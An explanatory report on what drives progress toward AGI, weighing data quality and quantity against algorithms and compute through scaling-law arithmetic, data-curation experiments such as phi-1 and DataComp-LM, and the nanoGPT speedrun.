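# Data or algorithms: what drives progress toward artificial general intelligence

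## What counts as data, as algorithms and as compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though forecasters define the threshold differently. The closest systems so far are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. These models have improved quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, traces the progress to three inputs. Compute, the computing power used in training, has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most of it. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms get more performance out of the same compute.

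Hardly anyone disputes that data, algorithms and compute all contribute to AI progress, but people disagree about how much each contributes. Some researchers credit data with most of the gains, others algorithms, and others the growth of compute. The answer affects estimates of when AGI might arrive. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about how to classify improvements, because one study counts as data what another counts as algorithms. Resolving these differences takes some knowledge of how developers build the models.

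### How a foundation model learns

Nearly all current foundation models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The first and usually broadest stage of training is pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the next token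 in the text serves as the label, so no person has to provide one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the same process as training a compressor on a very large body of data. The two descriptions are equivalent because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For each token in a text that the model did not train on, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared, and these values are averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one eighth has a loss of 2.08. Perplexity, which also falls as prediction improves, is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 8 in these examples.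 It amounts to the number of equally likely options among which the model is guessing.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss curve OpenAI released in November 2026 was measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, so its values can't be compared with a loss on web pages. Comparisons are even harder when two models have trained on different data, because a model whose training text resembles the test text has an advantage. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment on small models, scored its models on ten question-answering benchmarks instead of loss, although this made the results noisier.

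Loss also measures progress only in pretraining. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training, and that pretraining loss does not depend on any of this.

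### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an earlier paper by Kaplan and colleagues, gives a shortcut for estimating it. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To produce a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error costs about twice as much, another 4N. That is 6N per token, and over the whole run

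C ≈ 6ND.

The shortcut leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another across a passage, which is a small part of the total unless the passage is very long relative to the width of the network. Researchers also differ on what N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 2020 paper excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use, while the best-known later study counted all parameters.

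In the formula, compute (C) depends on the amount of data (D), so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train on more text only by making the model smaller. When a developer has "scaled up compute", some of that scaling has usually been extra data.

### The scaling law, and one worked example

How should a developer split a budget between model size and data? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

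L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Both penalties therefore shrink slowly, since doubling the model size cuts the size term by about a fifth and doubling the data cuts the data term by a little less.

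Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions on a pair of models. Gopher was a large language model that followed the habit of the time, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For about the same compute they trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both into the formula gives this:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
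| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By the shortcut, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's actual budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which nearly closes the gap. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's loss is 0.03 higher on the size term and 0.09 lower on the data term. The net difference of 0.06 is significant because most of Gopher's loss of 1.99 is irreducible. The two models also performed very differently in use. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

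The older habit came from the 2020 paper, which recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, so roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the parameter updates smaller over the course of a training run. The earlier study had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

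The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by around 13% for a typical dataset, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. The corrected fit, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, is consistent with 20. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still better, but by less than half the original margin.

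Twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained for far longer.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Researchers usually compare a better dataset with a better optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) by how much each reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose the old method reaches that level with 3 × 10²² operations and a new method reaches it with 10²². The new method has a compute multiplier of 3. Effective compute is the multiplier times the compute actually used, so a run of 10²⁴ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ and should perform like a run three times the size with the old one. Anson Ho (2026) of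 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calls all such gains at fixed training compute software progress, whether they come from data or from algorithms.

Multipliers are less reliable than they look, because correcting the fitted constants behind them can change them greatly. In the Chinchilla example, the old practice of training on 300 billion tokens would have needed a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. That result uses corrected values for the five fitted constants. With the values published in 2022, the multiplier is infinite. The irreducible loss and the data term alone add up to 1.941, already above Chinchilla's 1.937, and adding parameters cannot reduce either of them.

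A single multiplier is also accurate only if a method helps equally at every scale. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, have multipliers that grow with training compute, so a multiplier measured in a small experiment understates how much they help in a large run.

### Two boxes or three

Older studies divided progress into two categories. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated how much of the improvement across 231 language models greater scale could explain, and attributed the remainder to "algorithmic progress". The approach is still in use. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models by training compute, release date and developer, which again separates compute from everything else.

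Data has no category of its own. Its quantity is mostly counted with compute, because D is part of C, and the Epoch study reports a single share of the gains for "increased compute and training data". Its quality can only be counted in the remainder, which is labelled algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this label misrepresents what has driven recent models, and urges forecasters to use three terms instead of two. Ho, who led the 2024 study, now agrees that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

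How much of the remainder is data quality depends on the metric. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the 2024 study should have picked up little of it, because the study measured perplexity, and better training data improves perplexity on a fixed text only a little. He expects data to matter much more on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. That seems right, and it means that two studies can both report "algorithmic progress" but include different things in it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines innovations one at a time but still leaves part of the gains unexplained, and it lists data selection among several possible explanations.

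Analysts can agree on what a laboratory did and still credit its progress to different factors, depending on how they define data and algorithms. Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as much compute as it did for its last model. It also replaces raw web text with a corpus that is partly filtered and partly machine-written, which multiplies effective compute by 4, and adopts a new optimiser, which multiplies it by 2. Effective compute rises 80-fold. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives compute a little over half, data a bit under a third and the optimiser about a sixth. An analyst who counts data as part of algorithms reports that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. Another analyst, who treats data as a separate category but counts machine-written text as an algorithmic achievement, credits much of the data share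 to algorithms and may conclude that data hardly mattered.

### The borderline cases

From here on, algorithmic progress means gains from changes to the architecture, optimiser, objective or training procedure. Data progress means gains from using more training data, or data that is better selected, better targeted or synthetic. Sources that use "algorithmic progress" to mean all software progress are flagged. As a rough test that settles many cases, a gain counts as data progress if someone with an old training recipe would also get it by using the new dataset.

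**Synthetic data** is training material produced by a program, usually another AI model. It counts as data here, as it does in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One reader of Byrnes's essay disagrees, arguing that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, and cites AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Self-play does count as an algorithm, but it is a special case because the training procedure generates the data as the model improves, leaving no separate dataset to hand over. A file of machine-written mathematics problems can easily be handed over, so it counts as data.

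**Distillation**, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, also counts as data. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. The usual accounting treats this as a multiplier of more than thirty, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT itself. Training both models would take 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less compute, but as Ho notes, a developer who has trained models only up to a given compute budget can't use it to surpass them at that same budget. A multiplier from distillation is therefore weak evidence of progress at the frontier.

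**Reinforcement-learning environments** are the settings in which a model is trained by trial and error. Each includes tasks, something to act on, such as a copy of a shopping website or a computer terminal, and usually a program that checks the result. The environments and tasks count as data, the method that turns results into changes to the parameters counts as an algorithm, and the operations used in training count as compute. The same reader of Byrnes's essay points out that the tasks would have been useless before someone invented the method, and that the method would have had nothing to work on without tasks. Where the two arrived together, no rule can separate their contributions, so they should be credited jointly.

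**The training objective** is what the model has to predict, and it counts as an algorithm. One disputed case is fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's essay, lists it among the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues failed to test, while Byrnes counts it as data. Both descriptions fit, because developers change what the model has to predict by rearranging the training text. This report counts it as an algorithm because the rearranged text contains no new information. Rewording documents with a language model, which the same comment also lists as an algorithm, counts as data because it produces new text.

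Chinchilla's gain counts as algorithmic progress here, as it does for Epoch AI. It came from training on more than four times as many tokens, but the reason for the change was that Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to divide a compute budget, which is a matter of training procedure. Nobody had found better text or run short of the existing supply.

Engineering work that gets more operations per second out of the same chips can save a lot of money, but it does not change the number of operations in a run. When compute is measured in FLOP, the benefit of this work counts as growth in compute.

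### What caused past gains and what will limit future ones

Even with the terms fixed, "what drives progress?" can mean either which input produced the gains so far or which one will limit the next gains. Evidence about past gains does not settle the second question. If better selection of web text produced most of the improvement since 2019, data was the main driver, but it may also be the first input to stall. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises this possibility, since sifting a fixed stock of text can only yield so much. Data progress might instead speed up if automated researchers can test new data mixtures faster than people can.

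Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is only about future limits. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI systems down but not stop them from improving their successors at an accelerating pace. That could be true even if data has produced most of the gains so far.

With Gopher, the source of past progress differed from the limit on further progress. In the years before 2022, developers kept their training sets near 300 billion tokens and built ever larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues credit the growth in model size with the advances of that period. By the time of Gopher, the size term in their loss formula had fallen to 0.05, while the data term was 0.25 (0.13 on the corrected constants), so too little training data was holding the next model back.

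## The case that data leads

The view that data matters more than clever methods is older than the transformer. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, argued that human language is too irregular for elegant theories, and that researchers should rely on very large collections of text instead. All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released counts of the word sequences in a trillion words of web text. The text was unannotated and full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. But it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, an older standard collection, and the three researchers thought its size outweighed its faults.

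"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) takes its main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, where huge tables of short phrases and their frequencies worked better than more elaborate models built from less text. It also cites a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an object from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The program did badly with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

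Halevy and colleagues argued for the value of having more data. Today's advocates of data care more about which text a model learns from, and some of the experiments below discard nine-tenths of the available text.

Another historical argument compares dates. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* lists six famous advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average they came about 18 years after the key algorithm but less than three years after the key dataset. Google's 2014 image classifier, for example, used a 25-year-old type of network and a four-year-old collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet. The pattern is suggestive, but the dating favours data because it traces each algorithm back to an early ancestor, ignoring later improvements, and each dataset only to the version that researchers used. Computers also became vastly faster over those 18 years, so a shortage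 of computing power could explain the delay just as well.

### Morris's four leaps

In 2025, the AI researcher Jack Morris extended the argument to language models in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He named four major advances in AI and paired each with a source of data that nobody had used at scale before.

| Leap | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
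| Transformers and language models (2017–2018) | Text from the web |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (InstructGPT, 2022) | People's judgements of which text is good |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, 2024) | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check a model's output |

Morris argues that the underlying ideas were mostly old. The loss that developers minimise in pretraining goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning in post-training goes back to methods from 1992. Without the transformer, some other architecture might have learned from the web instead. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. He thinks a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it, so he expects the next leap to come from an untapped source such as video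 or robots.

The second leap relied on web text, which was available long before the transformer. In 2009 Halevy and colleagues wrote that Google's trillion words, over three times as much text as Gopher trained on, could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". Google had published only counts of sequences up to five words long, so outsiders could not have trained a modern language model on the release, but the company had the text itself. It lacked a good enough method and fast enough computers. Morris says that transformers "unlocked" the web, but then the method deserves much of the credit. The state-space model is also weak support for his view, since it took hundreds of changes to the architecture to reach a level that transformers had already shown to be possible. His account works better for ImageNet and human feedback, where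 somebody had to create the data first.

### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge's essay of August 2025 makes a narrower case, about models from roughly the previous three years. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge thinks matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were infinite. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports MMLU scores for Llama 2 and for Qwen-2, an earlier model in the same series as Qwen3. At 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 scored 45.8% and Qwen-2 scored 71.9%. Millidge notes that Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so some of the gain comes from scale rather than data quality.

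Millidge attributes most of the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 to training text aimed at the tasks that developers measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, some of which happened to contain mathematics or code, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, which may partly reflect growing familiarity with the kind of thinking that IQ tests reward. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

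Laboratories also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they buy reinforcement learning environments. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, each have revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. He guesses that this spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to show it. Outsiders see little of this work, so they can easily mistake it for algorithmic progress. Millidge does credit some new methods, including reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and the Muon optimiser, and he thought algorithms were contributing more in 2025 than from 2022 to 2024.

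Millidge's essay rests on experience in the field, so he proposed an experiment to settle the question. Researchers would train models with a 2022 architecture and training recipe and with 2025 ones, each on a 2022 dataset, such as the publicly available Pile, and on a 2025 dataset, such as Qwen3's. All four models would use the same compute, and comparing them would show whether the gains came from the data or from the architecture and recipe. Millidge said he would bet "very substantially" on the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* carried out a test of this kind in 2026.

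### Same model, different data

Researchers have repeatedly kept a model fixed and changed only its training data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to rate how useful about 100,000 samples of Python code would be to a beginner, then trained a classifier to extend the ratings to 35 million files. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the raw code levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The same model reached 17.7% when trained on the filtered code, and 20.1% when textbooks written by GPT-3.5 were added.

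They then built phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, and finished its training on machine-written exercises. It solved 50.6% of the problems. StarCoder, a code model with 12 times as many parameters, solved about 41% with its best prompt and used more than 200 times as much training compute, estimated with the 6ND shortcut. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) applied the approach to general text. One of its models, trained only on the 15% of a web page collection that a filter kept, outperformed a Falcon model of the same size trained on the full collection.

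DataComp-LM turned such comparisons into a competition. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, and standard code trains the same transformer on each selection. Li and colleagues ran 416 initial experiments and scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 34.2 when trained on C4, an older web dataset, and 36.9 on RefinedWeb, a more carefully cleaned one. Their best filter, a very simple classifier, raised the score to 41.0 by keeping the tenth of pages most like a set of instruction-and-answer examples and popular explanations from Reddit. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the model scored only 35.7, so a filter's performance depends heavily on what its designers consider good text.

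In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered web text for educational value. They used Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages, then trained a classifier on the ratings to select 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu, from a collection of 15 trillion. They trained identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Training on the educational text raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%.

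More recent projects rewrite pages as well as selecting them. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used small language models to turn web pages into formats such as questions and answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of this data matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. Training was 7.7 times faster than with RedPajama and 2.7 times faster than with Nemotron-Synth, a strong rival dataset that also consists of rewritten pages. The second comparison is more informative, especially as the work comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models of the same design, each on a different dataset. The best DataComp-LM dataset gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks, while a mixture of web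 text and pages rewritten as tables, each with a question and answer, gave 17.2.

None of these controlled comparisons used a model larger than 8 billion parameters. In DataComp-LM, datasets ranked similarly at different model sizes, with a correlation of 0.98 between results at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the size of the gain may be less consistent. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study of over 500 models, found that the best share of the text to keep rises with compute, from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³. Strict selection therefore suits small models best, and a multiplier measured on them may overstate the gain for the largest runs.

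### What a teacher model saves

Many of these datasets contain another model's output, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that model's knowledge. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a model 40% smaller than BERT that nearly matched it with far less compute by using BERT as a teacher. The smaller model learned to reproduce the probabilities that BERT assigns to every candidate for a missing word. These carry more information than the right answer alone because they also show which wrong answers are plausible. Training took eight graphics processors about 90 hours. RoBERTa, an improved BERT trained without a teacher, used 1,024 processors of the same type for a day, or 34 times as much processor time.

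This comparison leaves out BERT's own training. Sanh and colleagues also copied every second layer of BERT into the student, DistilBERT, before training it. Starting from random values instead lowered its score of 77 on a set of nine language tests by 3.7 points. Copied parameters are not data, so the DistilBERT result overstates how much a teacher's output can save by itself.

The compute figure for phi-1 also leaves something out, namely GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks and exercises. The teacher model seems to matter less when it rewrites web pages. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting models of different sizes and got an average score of 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter model. If the benefit came mainly from the teacher's knowledge, the larger model should have helped more. The benefit more likely comes from presenting the same information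 in a more usable form.

### Does targeted data only raise test scores?

The main objection to the data position is that developers choose text because it raises benchmark scores, so scores may rise much more than general ability. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the MMLU and HellaSwag benchmarks and retrained the model, both scores rose slightly. An effect from training on material that merely resembles the test is harder to rule out. Gunasekar and colleagues tested for this by splitting the HumanEval problems by whether phi-1's training exercises included a close match.

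| | 71 problems with a close match | 93 problems without one | All 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 81.7% | 26.9% | 50.6% |
| phi-1, retrained without the close matches | 74.6% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder | 57.7% | 29.0% | 41.5% |

Most of phi-1's lead is on problems that resemble its training exercises. On the rest, it is roughly level with StarCoder. A separate team wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and with GPT-4 as the grader, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. A one-point difference on 50 problems is a tie, though Gunasekar and colleagues took the result as confirmation of phi-1's strength.

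Still, a tie with a model that used over 200 times the compute is impressive, even if part of the saving came from specialising in Python. Much of the gain from the exercises also seems to have carried over beyond HumanEval. The exercises raised phi-1's score by 22 points on that test and by 15 on the unusual problems, though the two tests are graded differently.

The best evidence on broader models comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. When the selection targeted the same ten benchmarks used to evaluate the models, training on the best DataComp-LM dataset took 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same performance, but the models trained on the selected pages lost some of their broader abilities. When the selection targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched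 or beat that dataset on the original ten. Gains therefore seem to be more general when the selection targets a wider range of benchmarks.

Even so, headline results often exaggerate the benefit of better data. The DataComp-LM model, trained with a seventh of Llama 2's compute, beat it by five points on MMLU, but the two were level on the 22-task score and Llama 2 was two points ahead across all 53 tasks. Penedo and colleagues found that their educational text made a model better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and Reddit. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriting pages as tables added 18.7 points on one reading-comprehension test but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.3 to 7.7. A gain that large on one test adds about 1.6 points to a 12-test average, nearly half of their dataset's overall lead. Niklaus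 and colleagues warn against confusing a dataset's general quality with its match to a benchmark's format.

Measuring loss on ordinary web text avoids the problem. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) did this with a model of 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of real text. With rephrased copies of that text added, the model reached the loss expected from 1.48 times as much real text, and the best variant raised this to 1.80. These results show that synthetic data can help where there is no benchmark to imitate. They measure savings in text under unlimited compute, so they are not comparable with compute multipliers.

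Millidge largely accepts the objection, but replies that developers measure the skills people want, so losing other skills hardly matters. This is a good reply for tests that resemble real work, such as programming tasks, but a weaker one for multiple-choice exams, because few people need an AI system to take them.

### Hand-made data and AGI timelines

The same reasoning led Millidge to expect AGI slightly later. If a laboratory must pay experts to demonstrate each skill, he argues, its models still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI would need. He compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers had to encode specialists' reasoning by hand. Covering all human knowledge and skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

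One reader of the essay called its view reasonable but gave substantial weight to an opposing hypothesis, without claiming to know which was right. On this hypothesis, a company can identify a valuable skill that its models lack, build data for it, train on that data and move on to the next skill. Repeating this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models learn far less efficiently than people. AI systems are also starting to help build the data. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on how much training in one skill improves others. The experiments above found that gains carried over between tasks such as two sets of programming problems, but these tasks are too similar to settle the question.

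## The case that algorithms lead

People who say that algorithms lead may mean that better algorithms have already produced most of the gains, or that AGI will require new methods, however much data and compute developers add to present ones. A person can hold either view without the other. Steven Byrnes thinks that learning algorithms have improved fairly little since the transformer, yet he expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm. Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress (a phrase laboratories often use for all software gains) has dominated in recent years, but that does not commit him to thinking present methods will fall short.

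### A contest with fixed data

The nanoGPT speedrun is a good source of the first kind of evidence, because its entrants compete on method alone. They train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on held-out web pages falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27, and the fastest run takes the record. Keller Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lets them change almost anything except the stream of text. The starting point, in May 2024, was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes. The record had fallen to under three minutes by January 2025 and to 39.9 seconds by the autumn of 2026. Herman Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

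| Change | Time before | Time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| Several updates to the architecture | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 30% |
| Extra embeddings for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 5% |
| A bundle of changes, including a very large table of embeddings | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% |
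| Hints from a lookup table of text | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

Muon is the contest's best-known product. Most of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices. Any proposed change G to such a matrix can be written as a product USVᵀ, where U and V contain a set of independent directions and S contains the strength of each. Muon replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the change. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much per token and takes less than 2% more time.

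Other records changed attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. The FlexAttention record replaced full attention over 1,024 tokens with more selective attention over a stream of 64,000. The next record limited attention to a short span of preceding tokens at first and lengthened the span as training went on, which saved another 7%.

By early 2025, a record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. Record runs had become 15 times faster while using 14 times fewer tokens, so most of the speedup came from learning more from each token rather than from processing tokens faster.

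Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating the operations used in each record run. Engineering that saves time without saving operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. He also had Anthropic's model Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture, optimiser or systems, and spot-checked the results. Architecture contributed most, but the category covers fairly small design choices, such as activation functions and connections that skip layers, and no entrant replaced the transformer. Many records combined several changes, so the ranking is rough.

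### How much of the speedup was new

Karpathy's baseline was well behind the best practice of 2024, and much of the early progress was catching up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, which is more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6.

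Gundlach allows for this by spreading the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. The same calculation for the 39.9-second record, using time instead of operations, gives about 1.8-fold a year. Both rates are well below the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute.

Data and algorithm deserve joint credit for Brunborg's record, so the 39.9-second record is a better guide to what algorithms achieved by themselves. In Brunborg's method, the main processors train the model while otherwise idle processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, its loss was between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model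 without hints, although most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases. The method draws on nearly four times as much text as Karpathy's run did, and no older method could have used that much text in seven seconds.

The ideas do not seem to be running out. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, despite heavy optimisation, and then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, and that this figure hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. One contributor said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR estimated that all the work up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, less than a year of one person's time, excluding the research behind the imported techniques.

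### What small models cannot show

The speedrun model has about 124 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Chinchilla, so the contest is a poor test of innovations whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer. It also rewards tricks that work only on small models. Jordan expects some of the winning changes, such as a cap on how extreme the model's raw predictions can be, not to carry over to larger models. Like any measure of pretraining loss, the contest leaves out post-training.

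Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That was 2.5 times cheaper, while training in the small contest had become about 3.5 times faster by then. Muon has been used at a much larger scale, in the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A contest that fixes the data also can't show that algorithms matter more than data, just as DataComp-LM, which fixed the model, couldn't show the reverse. To compare them, Gundlach went back to the original GPT-2. Karpathy matched the smallest version's HellaSwag score with under 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. Including this tenfold saving raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to 300-fold. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on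 the same text many times and had not known the best dataset size, both matters of training procedure. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4, which on a logarithmic scale is between an eighth and a quarter of the total gain.

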